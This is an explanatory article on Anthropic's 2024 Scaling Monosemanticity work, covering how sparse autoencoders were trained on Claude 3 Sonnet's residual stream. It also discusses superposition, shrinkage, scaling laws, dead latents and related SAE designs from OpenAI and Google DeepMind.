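# Scaling Monosemanticity: Anthropic's Sparse Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

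## The question the project set out to answer

In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a way to split the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, into millions of separate units, many of which a person could name. One unit responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another responded to discussion of brain science.

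The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand a neural network by taking it apart and finding out what each component does. Choosing the components is hard because training sets the billions of numbers inside a language model, and no programmer decides what any of them stands for. By late 2023 the Anthropic team had a method that found sensible components in a very small model. Nobody yet knew whether it would work on a large one, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports the team's attempt to find out.

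### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (common words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of simple units called neurons that processes each token's vector separately.

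Each of these parts reads the vector, computes something and adds the result to the vector rather than overwriting it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the token's starting embedding plus everything that earlier parts have added (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) likens it to a wide radio band on which every component transmits and receives at its own frequencies. Layers communicate only through this stream, so interpreting it halfway through the model would show much of what the model has computed by that point.

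The stream keeps the same width from the first layer to the last. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists widths of 768 numbers per token for the smallest GPT-2, 8,192 for the largest Llama 2 and 12,288 for GPT-3.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Noting what makes each neuron fire is an obvious first step, but it only sometimes works. Some neurons in image models reliably detect curves, but often a neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in the small language model they studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An observer learns very little from seeing that one is active, because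 the possible causes are unrelated.

The residual stream is even harder to interpret because it has no neurons to inspect. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains why with a thought experiment about word embeddings that also applies to the stream. If you apply any invertible linear transformation to the vector and build its inverse into the weights that read it, the model behaves exactly as before, though every coordinate now means something different. So there is no special reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 400th, to stand for anything. If the stream has meaningful parts, they are directions in the space that researchers have to find.

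### Concepts as directions

The idea that directions carry the meaning is the linear representation hypothesis. On this view a model represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its activations, and the distance along that direction gives the strength of the concept in the present context. When several concepts are present their contributions add:

$$\mathbf{x} = x_1\mathbf{W}_1 + x_2\mathbf{W}_2 + \dots$$

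where each $\mathbf{W}_i$ is a direction and each $x_i$ a strength. The best-known evidence is older than transformers. In word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction of their own.

The way neural networks compute also supports the linear representation hypothesis. Most of their computation consists of weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out a direction in a single step, whereas a concept stored in a more tangled form would take several layers to recover. The hypothesis only requires the last step, from the strengths of concepts to the vector, to be linear, so the computation that gets from text to those strengths can be arbitrarily complicated.

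A space of 768 dimensions holds at most 768 directions at right angles to each other, but a model trained on much of the internet would presumably benefit from representing far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model can fit them in by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

High-dimensional spaces can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than they have dimensions. Overlap between directions is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. In a simulation, Luisto fitted 8,000 directions into 768 dimensions with no pair overlapping by more than about 0.08, which puts every pair within five degrees of a right angle. If each direction represents a concept and one concept is active at strength 10, a reading along any other concept's direction picks up a false signal of at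 most about 0.8.

Wider spaces have room for even more directions with little overlap. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$, a standard result that the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives. That is about 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.011 at 8,192. The forum post *how much superposition is there* estimates each direction's largest overlap with any other, and calculates that it is smaller for ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions than for 100,000 directions in 768.

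The false signals are the price of the arrangement. One active concept produces a faint hum on the others, but if thousands were active at once the hum would drown everything. Superposition therefore pays only when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a network small enough to draw on paper, which had to store five features in two dimensions:

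- With features that were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three.
- With each feature absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The network's nonlinear step helps make this possible by setting negative values to zero, which filters out some of the interference.

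Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) later quantified this tradeoff in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They consider $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once, and require that a simple weighted sum can recover each one. They prove that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough, and that nearly that many are necessary. The total number of features can thus grow exponentially with the width of the model, but the width needed grows roughly with the square of the number active at once. The theorem shows that superposition could work at scale, but not whether real models use it. Elhage and colleagues had said it was very unclear how much of their toy result would carry over to real models.

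Later work has complicated the simple picture in which feature directions are spread evenly apart. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models place related concepts at smaller angles to each other, which lets those concepts share information. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) replaces the single direction with a small subspace for features that cannot be broken down into independent one-dimensional parts. Neither paper overturns the basic idea, but both matter for any method that outputs a list of single directions, because such a list might split one multidimensional concept into several entries.

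### The idea of a sparse dictionary

If the two hypotheses are roughly right, every activation vector is the sum of a few directions from some long list. Researchers want to recover that list, and dictionary learning is a family of methods for doing so from the vectors alone. The researcher records a very large number of activation vectors, and an algorithm searches for a set of directions from which it can approximately rebuild each vector by adding up a few in the right amounts. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts to look for. Afterwards, people read the passages of text on which a given direction is active and try to say what the passages have in common.

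The list has thousands of entries and each vector has only hundreds of numbers, so infinitely many combinations of entries would rebuild the vector perfectly. Requiring a combination to use few entries narrows them down. Mathematicians call this problem compressed sensing. Its exact form is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact solution at any useful size.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates dictionary learning with relatively little compute. Its first layer converts an activation vector into a much longer list of unit activations, nearly all of them zero. Its second layer rebuilds the original vector by adding up one direction per active unit. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes unit activity. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic algorithms before choosing SAEs, partly because SAEs can handle billions of data points. They also reasoned that a stronger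 algorithm might find structure that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE resembles an MLP layer and should be about as able to separate features.

An SAE's dictionary is the full set of directions it has learned. Each unit in the dictionary is called a latent, and a latent that has been interpreted is called a feature, as in "the Golden Gate Bridge feature". Anthropic's papers use "feature" for all latents, whether or not they have been interpreted.

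### What the one-layer study found

Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. They studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, which was about the simplest language model that still had the problem. They trained SAEs of various sizes on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations and examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those where it was strongly active. No neuron matched it. The closest one responded to a mix of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. Deleting the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Because the SAE isn't trained on the model's output, this effect is evidence that the model uses the feature's direction. Another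 feature responded to DNA sequences written out in letters.

The team chose those examples because they were easy to check, so it also drew a wider sample. An annotator scored 162 neurons and features on how well an explanation fitted, without knowing which were which. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis, and 12 for features. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The annotator was one of the paper's authors, and the sample was small. Automated scoring by Claude also favored features, and Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the core result on a different one-layer model.

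The dictionary captured only part of the layer. When the researchers replaced the real activations with its reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the MLP layer brings to prediction. A dictionary of 131,072 latents raised this to 94.5%. The researchers advised treating such percentages with considerable caution, because they expected a long tail of rare features in which each further gain needs more latents than the last.

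### Why a large model was a different matter

The most obvious worry was the compute needed to train an SAE. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a dictionary a hundred times larger than a 10,000-neuron MLP layer would need an SAE with about 20 billion parameters, for that layer alone. Many of the features would be rare, so the SAE might have to process a substantial part of the large model's training text before they appeared often enough for it to learn them. They thought it plausible that training the SAE would take more compute than training the model it was meant to explain. No one knew how the right dictionary size or the amount of data would grow with the model.

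A one-layer model is also an unusually easy case. Its features affect the output almost directly and in a nearly linear way, which makes the features themselves more likely to be linear. Towards Monosemanticity noted that this could make its results less likely to carry over to deeper networks. A parallel project by Cunningham and colleagues offered some reassurance by finding interpretable features in a six-layer model, but six layers is still small. Templeton and colleagues later wrote that the obstacle might be practical engineering or some more basic difference in how large models operate.

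### Claude 3 Sonnet and the 2024 paper

Anthropic released the Claude 3 family on 4 March 2024. The company's announcement, carried in AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), ranks the three models in ascending order of capability as Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Sonnet was also the middle model in price. *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* (Willison, 2024) lists it at $3 per million input tokens, against $0.25 for Haiku and $15 for Opus. All three accept images as well as text.

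Templeton and colleagues studied the finetuned version of Sonnet, which had been further trained into an assistant, rather than the base model from the first round of training on text. Anthropic had this exact model in production when the team wrote the paper. They took activations from the residual stream at the middle layer, whereas the 2023 study had used MLP neurons, and trained three dictionaries, the largest with about 34 million latents.

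The paper came out on 21 May 2024, less than eight months after the one-layer study, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series for interpretability research. A version with appendices appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 28 May 2026.

Scaling Monosemanticity lists six key results. Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features in a large model. Scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating computing budget to results, can guide the training. The features are highly abstract: many respond to the same concept in different languages and in images, and to both general discussion of a thing and specific instances of it. The size a dictionary needs to contain a feature for a concept appears to depend systematically on how common the concept is. Researchers can steer the model by turning features up or down, which Anthropic demonstrated to the public within days through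 Golden Gate Claude, a version of Sonnet fixated on the bridge. Finally, some features relate to safety concerns such as deception, sycophancy, bias and dangerous content. Because a model can represent lying without itself lying, the paper warns against reading much into the mere existence of these features.

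## How the three dictionaries were built and trained

Templeton and colleagues collected data for the dictionaries by running Claude 3 Sonnet over a large body of text and recording each token's residual stream vector at the middle layer. Sonnet's weights stayed fixed. The SAEs received only the recorded vectors, not the text.

### Why the middle of the residual stream

Anthropic trained the SAEs on the residual stream partly to save compute. The residual stream is narrower than an MLP layer, and an SAE's size grows in proportion to the width of the vectors it reconstructs.

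The team also wanted to limit a problem it calls cross-layer superposition. Training adjusts all of a model's layers together, and nothing favors building a given feature in layer 17 over layer 18, so each layer may end up computing part of it. An SAE trained on a single MLP layer would then find only a fragment. The residual stream adds together the fragments from all earlier layers, but an SAE at the middle layer still misses whatever later layers contribute. Templeton and colleagues consider the problem very fundamental and do not know how to solve it.

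The team chose the middle layer because they expected it to contain interesting, abstract features. Later in 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI instead took vectors from five sixths of the way through GPT-4 for *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They reasoned that a late layer should contain many features without yet being specialized for predicting the next token.

The team recorded the finetuned Sonnet's activity as it processed text resembling parts of its pretraining data. This text included no images and no conversations in the "Human" and "Assistant" format on which Anthropic finetunes Claude, so features that matter mainly in conversation had little chance to enter the dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues list this among the work's superficial limitations, and they are somewhat encouraged that the features responded to images anyway.

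### Encoder, decoder and loss

Before training, the team multiplied all the vectors by a single constant so that their average squared length equaled $D$, the width of the residual stream. Anthropic has not disclosed Sonnet's width. If it were 10,000, a typical scaled vector would have a length of about 100.

The SAE then processes a scaled vector $\mathbf{x}$ in two steps. Each latent $i$ has an encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$, which determines when the latent is active, and a bias $c_i$, which shifts the point at which it switches on:

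$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. Each latent also has a decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned constant vector and $F$ is the number of latents. The three dictionaries have 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. The largest is 256 times the size of the biggest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained in 2023.

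Training lowers a loss with two parts, averaged over all the training vectors:

$$\text{loss} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\left(f_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + f_2\|\mathbf{d}_2\| + \dots + f_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\right)$$

The first part is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with the total size of the latent activations. The team set $\lambda$, the weight on this penalty, to 5.

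The team wants a low L0, which is the number of active latents. Training works by following slopes, so it cannot directly lower a count, which jumps from one whole number to the next. The team uses the L1 penalty instead because it has a slope everywhere and pushes small activations all the way to zero.

A $\lambda$ of 5 is meaningful only with the scaling step, because doubling the length of every vector would quadruple the squared error but only double the penalty. Anthropic fixed the scale to let researchers reuse the same $\lambda$ on models of different sizes. Its single scaling constant preserves differences in vector length between tokens, which Gao and colleagues discarded by rescaling each vector to length 1.

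### Why the penalty includes the decoder norm

If the penalty depended on $f_i$ alone, training could halve every $f_i$ and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero without switching off any latents.

In 2023 the team closed this loophole by holding every decoder vector at length 1. For Sonnet, it let the lengths vary and multiplied each activation by the length, or norm, of its decoder vector. Halving one factor and doubling the other leaves the product unchanged, so this rescaling gains nothing. The product is also the length of what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues call this product the "feature activation".

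Trenton Bricken, the lead author of the 2023 study, proposed the change. In April, *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from the team, described it as probably the most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*. The benefit must come from easier training. Anyone can rescale an SAE with free decoder lengths to lengths of 1 without changing its output or loss, and the team does this after training to simplify its analysis. The best possible dictionary is therefore the same under both schemes, but gradient descent evidently gets closer to it when the lengths can vary.

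### The training recipe

For details of training, the Sonnet paper refers readers to the April update. The update gives defaults for SAEs in general, and the Sonnet runs may have departed from them:

- The optimizer is Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and no weight decay.
- The learning rate is $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and falls linearly to zero over the last 20% of training.
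- Each step uses a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 vectors, and a run has 200,000 steps.
- The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ starts at 0 and rises linearly to 5 over the first 5% of training.
- Decoder vectors start in random directions with a length of about 0.1, and each encoder vector starts as a copy of its decoder vector.
- If the gradient's total length exceeds 1, the training code scales it down to 1.

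With the larger batch, a default run covers about 820 million vectors. The ramp in $\lambda$ presumably lets latents learn useful directions before the penalty starts switching them off. The update describes the scaling step as setting the average length to $\sqrt{D}$, while the paper sets the average squared length to $D$. The two are nearly equivalent if most vectors have similar lengths.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* confirms that the Sonnet runs used a coefficient of 5. The team tried a narrow range of learning rates, kept the one with the lowest loss, and used scaling laws to set the number of training steps for the largest dictionary.

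Anthropic cautions that it had not tested every decision in this recipe separately. The team also aimed only for a lower loss, as a proxy for features that people can understand. Nobody had a principled way to decide how much reconstruction error to accept for a given gain in sparsity, so the team chose $\lambda = 5$ by judging what produced useful features.

### Shuffling the data and splitting the SAE

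Most of the new work in the project was engineering. In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the forum writer Joel Burget saw few innovations and mostly existing techniques applied to a larger model.

Training still took effort because SAEs this large have so many weights. The encoder and decoder each hold $F \times D$ numbers. If we take a width $D$ of 10,000 for illustration, the smallest of the three dictionaries would have about 21 billion weights, close to the 20 billion that Bricken and colleagues had worried about in 2023. The largest would have about 670 billion. No single chip available in 2024 could hold that many, and Adam stores extra numbers for each weight.

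Adly Templeton therefore implemented tensor parallelism, which splits the weight matrices themselves across several chips. A natural way to divide an SAE is to give each chip a share of the latents. Each chip computes its latents' activations and their part of the reconstruction, and the parts are then summed across chips. Training SAEs on small models now takes less hardware. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire, describes training an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on a single GPU by storing most numbers at lower precision. The test used Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-3B, which are far narrower than the illustrative width of 10,000.

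The training vectors also have to be in random order. A language model processes a passage from start to finish, so neighboring vectors come from the same passage and have a lot in common. An unshuffled batch of 4,096 might cover only a few documents, and each training step would pull the SAE toward those documents' topics.

Shuffling data is easy when it fits in a computer's memory, but activation data is much bulkier than text. A vector of 10,000 numbers takes 20,000 bytes at two bytes per number, compared with a few bytes for a token. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI.com of Anthropic's post *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, puts the amount of data at 100 terabytes, or about 5 billion such vectors. Strad's *4 Lessons from Anthropic on Scaling Interpretability*, which summarizes a discussion among the team's researchers, puts it in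 petabytes. Both accounts are second-hand, so these figures are only a rough guide.

According to the consultancy's summary, the team's first shuffling method reread the entire dataset for each chunk of shuffled output, which took days at this scale. The replacement is a multi-pass shuffle. Each pass scatters the data at random into smaller piles, which many machines can work on at the same time, until each pile is small enough to shuffle in memory. Jonathan Marcus built the new shuffle with help from Tom Conerly. Strad reports that the old method had increasingly slowed experiments before the team decided a redesign was worth the time.

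### How many latents are active at once

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. For the largest, that is fewer than one in 100,000. The count was still high for the time. Burget contrasted it with a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 active latents for most models.

With a high L0, a person has to read many active latents to learn what the model represents at a token. A high L0 can also be a sign of poor latents. The March issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) commented on another group's SAEs for a small model that plays the board game Othello. Those SAEs used about 60 to 100 active latents to rebuild vectors of only 128 numbers. In the Anthropic team's experience, latents in such dictionaries tend to respond to unrelated things when they are weakly active. This is less of a concern for Sonnet, since 300 latents would be only 3% of a vector width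 of 10,000.

Joseph Bloom, who had published open-source SAEs for GPT-2, replied to Burget that the right L0 was unsettled. He suggested that the true L0 might be very high or might depend on model size and text length, and that weakly active latents might contribute too little to cause practical problems. He warned against treating the old range as a target for its own sake.

Anthropic's April figures support his caution. On the residual stream of a four-layer model, with 131,072 latents, the team found:

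| $\lambda$ | Active latents per token | Reconstruction error (normalized) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 33 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 |

The same L1 coefficient of 5 gave 33 active latents in a small model and up to 300 in Sonnet, presumably because Sonnet represents more at each token. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents cut the number of active latents (L0) by 30% while changing the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%.

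### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty is meant to switch off latents that contribute little, but it also penalizes the latents that stay on, and it penalizes stronger activations more. Training therefore produces activations that are too low, an effect researchers call shrinkage.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for one latent. Give it a decoder vector of length 1, and suppose its concept is present in the vector with true strength $a$. If no other latent overlaps with it, the best activation $f$ minimizes

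$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The derivative with respect to $f$ is $-2(a - f) + \lambda$, and setting it to zero gives

$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 5$, the formula makes every activation 2.5 too low. If $a$ is below 2.5, the result is negative, which ReLU rules out, so the latent stays off and the concept is missing from the reconstruction.

This matters more for weaker concepts. In a vector of length 100, a concept with strength 50 comes out at 47.5, a loss of 5%, while one with strength 5 comes out at 2.5, a loss of 50%.

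Small losses on many latents also add up. If 300 latents with perpendicular directions were active and each fell short by 2.5, shrinkage alone would cause a squared error of $300 \times 2.5^2 = 1{,}875$, nearly a fifth of the average squared length of 10,000. This is only an illustration, since Sonnet's width is unknown and real directions overlap, but it makes it easier to see why Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harms SAEs regardless of their number of features or training compute.

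### Replacing the L1 penalty

In early 2024, researchers proposed correcting shrinkage by scaling up a trained dictionary's activations. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this recovers only a small part of what is lost. They built a new design at Google DeepMind that removes shrinkage during training, and compared it with an ordinary SAE whose directions they froze while they relearned the size of its activations. Relearning removed the underestimation, but the SAE still performed much worse than the new design, apparently because the L1 penalty had also led it to worse directions. If the same holds for Sonnet, rescaling the activations of the three dictionaries would not fully repair them.

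Their Gated SAE splits the encoder into two parts, a gate that decides whether a latent is on and a second part that estimates how strong it is. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't penalize an active latent for being strong. The gate's yes-or-no decision provides no gradient for training, so the penalty applies to the gate's score before the decision, and an extra loss term trains these scores to reconstruct the vector on their own. The two parts share their directions, so the design adds only two numbers per latent, but the extra term increases the compute for each training step by 50%.

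Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated SAEs on three models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to even out the compute. At many of the places they tested, Gated SAEs needed half as many active latents for the same fidelity. Human raters scored 342 latents from two of the models and found the two kinds of SAE about equally interpretable.

Gao and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, and its main loss is the squared error. Researchers can therefore choose L0 directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it, and no penalty shrinks the activations that remain. But TopK gives a simple token as many active latents as a complicated one. In tests with 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed vectors better than ReLU autoencoders at the same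 sparsity and about as well as Gated ones. Its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size.

Gao and colleagues also point out that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error does not guarantee a better dictionary. An infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each one its own latent, but a person would learn nothing from it.

A third approach replaces the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and the unreduced value above it. Each latent has its own learned threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had noticed that their Gated SAE is mathematically equivalent to a single encoder with this function, and the Google DeepMind group later built autoencoders that use it directly. The jump has no usable slope, so training uses an artificial one in a narrow band around the threshold.

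Anthropic adopted the JumpReLU in its own recipe, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) described in January of that year. The recipe also replaces the L1 penalty with

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\left(4 f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\right)$$

The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off just below 1. An activation of 1 already incurs 99.9% of the maximum penalty. The total penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active latents, which is what researchers had wanted from the start. In the one-latent example with the new default of $\lambda = 20$, activating the latent adds a penalty of about 20 and removes a squared error of $a^2$. This lowers the loss once $a$ exceeds about 4.5, and above that point the activation equals $a$ almost exactly.

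The new defaults also raise the batch size to 32,768, increase $\lambda$ over the whole run rather than the first 5%, and add a small penalty on inactive latents to help prevent them from dying.

Templeton and colleagues tried a tanh penalty before publishing the Sonnet paper. It improved their proxy measures of quality but made the features harder to interpret, for reasons they could not identify, and they stayed with L1. Eight months later, Anthropic's standard recipe combined tanh with a learned threshold that the Sonnet dictionaries lack.

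## How compute was divided and why many latents died

Besides the training recipe, a team has to decide how many latents a dictionary should have and how long to train it. Increasing either takes more compute, so a team with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a wide dictionary trained briefly and a narrow one trained for longer. Templeton and colleagues made this choice with scaling laws. They fitted curves to the results of many small runs and extended them to plan a large one. AI companies were already using scaling laws to decide how large a language model to build and how much text to train it on.

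### The method

The team compared runs by their training loss, an imperfect proxy for quality. In their experience, dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, fewer active latents per token and fewer dead latents (ones that never activate).

They also needed a measure of cost. The arithmetic in each training step grows in proportion to the number of latents $F$. Over $S$ steps, with the vector width and batch size held constant,

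$$\text{compute} \propto F \times S$$

Training one million latents for 200,000 steps takes as much compute as training four million for 50,000. The team used each training vector only once, so the number of steps also determined the amount of data.

The team then trained SAEs with a range of values for $F$ and $S$, holding the learning rate, batch size and other settings constant. Several combinations of $F$ and $S$ use the same compute budget. If $F$ is too small, the dictionary has too few directions to rebuild the vectors well, and if $F$ is too large, the latents get too little training, so the loss is lowest somewhere in between. The researchers found the best pair at each budget and extended the trend to the budget for the 34-million-latent run.

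In April 2024, Anthropic had described a trial of this method on a much smaller model, using SAEs trained on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. The trends looked similar when the researchers changed the relative weight of reconstruction error and L1 penalty in their measure of quality, or counted active latents instead of using the L1 penalty. They expected the details to depend on the model, the layer and the training settings. They also warned that at a large enough scale, a low loss might no longer indicate useful features, so somebody still had to inspect the features.

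### What the sweep found

On Sonnet, the lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, so each doubling of compute cut the loss by about the same percentage. The best numbers of latents and training steps also followed approximate power laws. The number of latents grew somewhat faster than the number of steps, though Templeton and colleagues cautioned that this might change with more compute.

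Anthropic did not publish the exponents and left the units off some of its plots, so any worked example has to use invented numbers. Suppose the best number of latents grows as compute to the power 0.55. The best number of steps must then grow as compute to the power 0.45, because the product of the two has to equal the budget. A budget 100 times larger buys

$$100^{0.55} \approx 12.6 \text{ times the latents and } 100^{0.45} \approx 7.9 \text{ times the steps.}$$

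The number of training vectors per latent falls by 37% in this example, and it falls under any split that increases latents faster than training steps. Templeton and colleagues also reasoned that if an SAE must see a concept some fixed number of times to learn it, the data it needs should grow in proportion to the number of features. A split chosen to minimize the loss gives a large dictionary less data than this estimate calls for.

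The first sweep used a single learning rate. The team then tested different learning rates at the best settings for several budgets, found that the best rate fell roughly as a power law in compute, and extrapolated to choose rates for the larger runs. Tuning the learning rate separately takes much less compute but could bias the result, because a rate that suits a small dictionary may be too high for a wide one and make wide dictionaries look worse than they are. Anthropic acknowledged in April that tuning the learning rate jointly with the other two numbers might change the trends.

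### Most of the largest dictionary was dead

At the end of training, the team ran each dictionary on a sample of 10 million tokens and counted a latent as dead if it was not active on any of them. The share of dead latents rose steeply with size:

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
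| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary is eight times as wide as the middle one but has only about 4.3 times as many live latents. Nearly 22 million of its latents never activated on the sample. How rare a concept the dictionary can represent depends on how many live latents it has, not on its nominal size.

Some of the "dead" latents may only be very rare. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance of not firing in the sample, and one that fires once in 100 million has a 90% chance. But because at most 300 latents are active per token, live latents in the largest dictionary fire, on average, at most about once in 39,000 tokens. The test is likely to miss only latents that fire far less often than that.

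The figures are surprising because Anthropic's update a month earlier, in April, had reported under 1% dead latents using the same 10-million-token threshold. It also described training dictionaries with widths in the single-digit millions "without issues". In May, 35% of the latents in a dictionary of four million were dead. The two reports may not contradict each other, because the April remark about width concerned the loss, which kept falling as dictionaries grew, and the detailed results in the update came from small models and dictionaries of 131,072 latents. The update also reported that the reconstruction error at the very start of training rose with width, and the team thought this might cause problems in large enough dictionaries.

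### How a latent dies and stays dead

A latent starts out pointing in a random direction, and training has to move it to a useful one while the L1 penalty pushes its activation down. This can be hard because, as in the earlier one-latent example of shrinkage, activating a latent lowers the loss only if the part of the vector that the other latents leave unexplained has a component of more than $\lambda/2$, or 2.5, along the latent's direction.

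The team scaled the training vectors to an average squared length of $D$, so a vector's component along a random direction is typically about 1, whatever Sonnet's width. Once other latents account for three quarters of the squared length, the remaining component is typically about 0.5, a fifth of what the latent needs. These numbers are rough because real activations are concentrated in some directions, but they support the earlier guess about why the recipe raises $\lambda$ gradually from zero.

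Each time a latent fires without improving the reconstruction, training pushes its activation down. Eventually its input to the ReLU is negative on every vector, where the ReLU's output and slope are both zero, so neither part of the loss produces a gradient for the latent's weights. Sonnet's weights are frozen, so the distribution of vectors doesn't change either, and ordinary training is unlikely to make the latent active again.

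Anthropic had traced part of this process in February 2024 while investigating why most latents in the widest dictionaries of its one-layer study fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda had found in his replication of the study that the encoder vectors of these latents all pointed in nearly the same direction, while their decoder vectors looked random. The Anthropic team concluded that these latents had never learned a useful decoder direction.

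The shared encoder direction was a side effect of how the 2023 SAEs subtracted a learned bias from the activations before encoding them. For neurons that were almost always close to zero, this subtraction left a nearly constant input. When training pushed a useless latent downward, it lowered the latent's bias and also adjusted its weights on these constant inputs, which had the same effect. Every failing latent went through the same adjustment, so their encoder vectors ended up alike. The team thought the underlying problem was that the L1 penalty killed latents before they found a useful direction, and they called this a constant struggle.

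Latents probably die more often in wide dictionaries because more of them are fitting the same structure. Some latents learn the common concepts early, which leaves the rest to learn rare concepts from fewer examples each.

### Remedies

An early remedy was resampling, in which the training code periodically gives dead latents new starting weights. Another was "ghost grads", an extra loss term that sends a gradient to dead latents, training them to reconstruct what the live ones miss. In February, Anthropic reported that a bug in its code had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and that fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost grads helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. In March, Anthropic reported that several of its earlier improvements no longer had a meaningful effect after other changes and bug fixes. By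 April, the standard recipe used neither resampling nor ghost grads because so few latents were dying.

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Only 7% of the latents were dead by the same 10-million-token test. That leaves about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice as wide.

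Without countermeasures they had seen as many as 90% of latents die, in tests with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small. Two changes fixed most of this. They started each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector, so that a latent initially fires on the same direction that it writes. They also added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which works as follows:

1. The training code flags every latent that has not been active for about 10 million tokens.
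2. On each vector, it picks the flagged latents with the largest values before the cutoff, typically 512 of them.
3. These latents try to rebuild the main dictionary's reconstruction error.
4. The training code adds their squared error to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32.

A dead latent therefore keeps receiving gradients that train it to capture structure the live latents don't reconstruct. AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute because it reuses the encoder's calculations.

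Anthropic's April recipe also matched the starting directions. If the Sonnet runs followed that recipe, matching the directions was not enough to prevent many latents from dying in a very wide dictionary. The comparison isn't a clean test of AuxK, though, because the two projects used different models, layers, sparsity methods and amounts of data.

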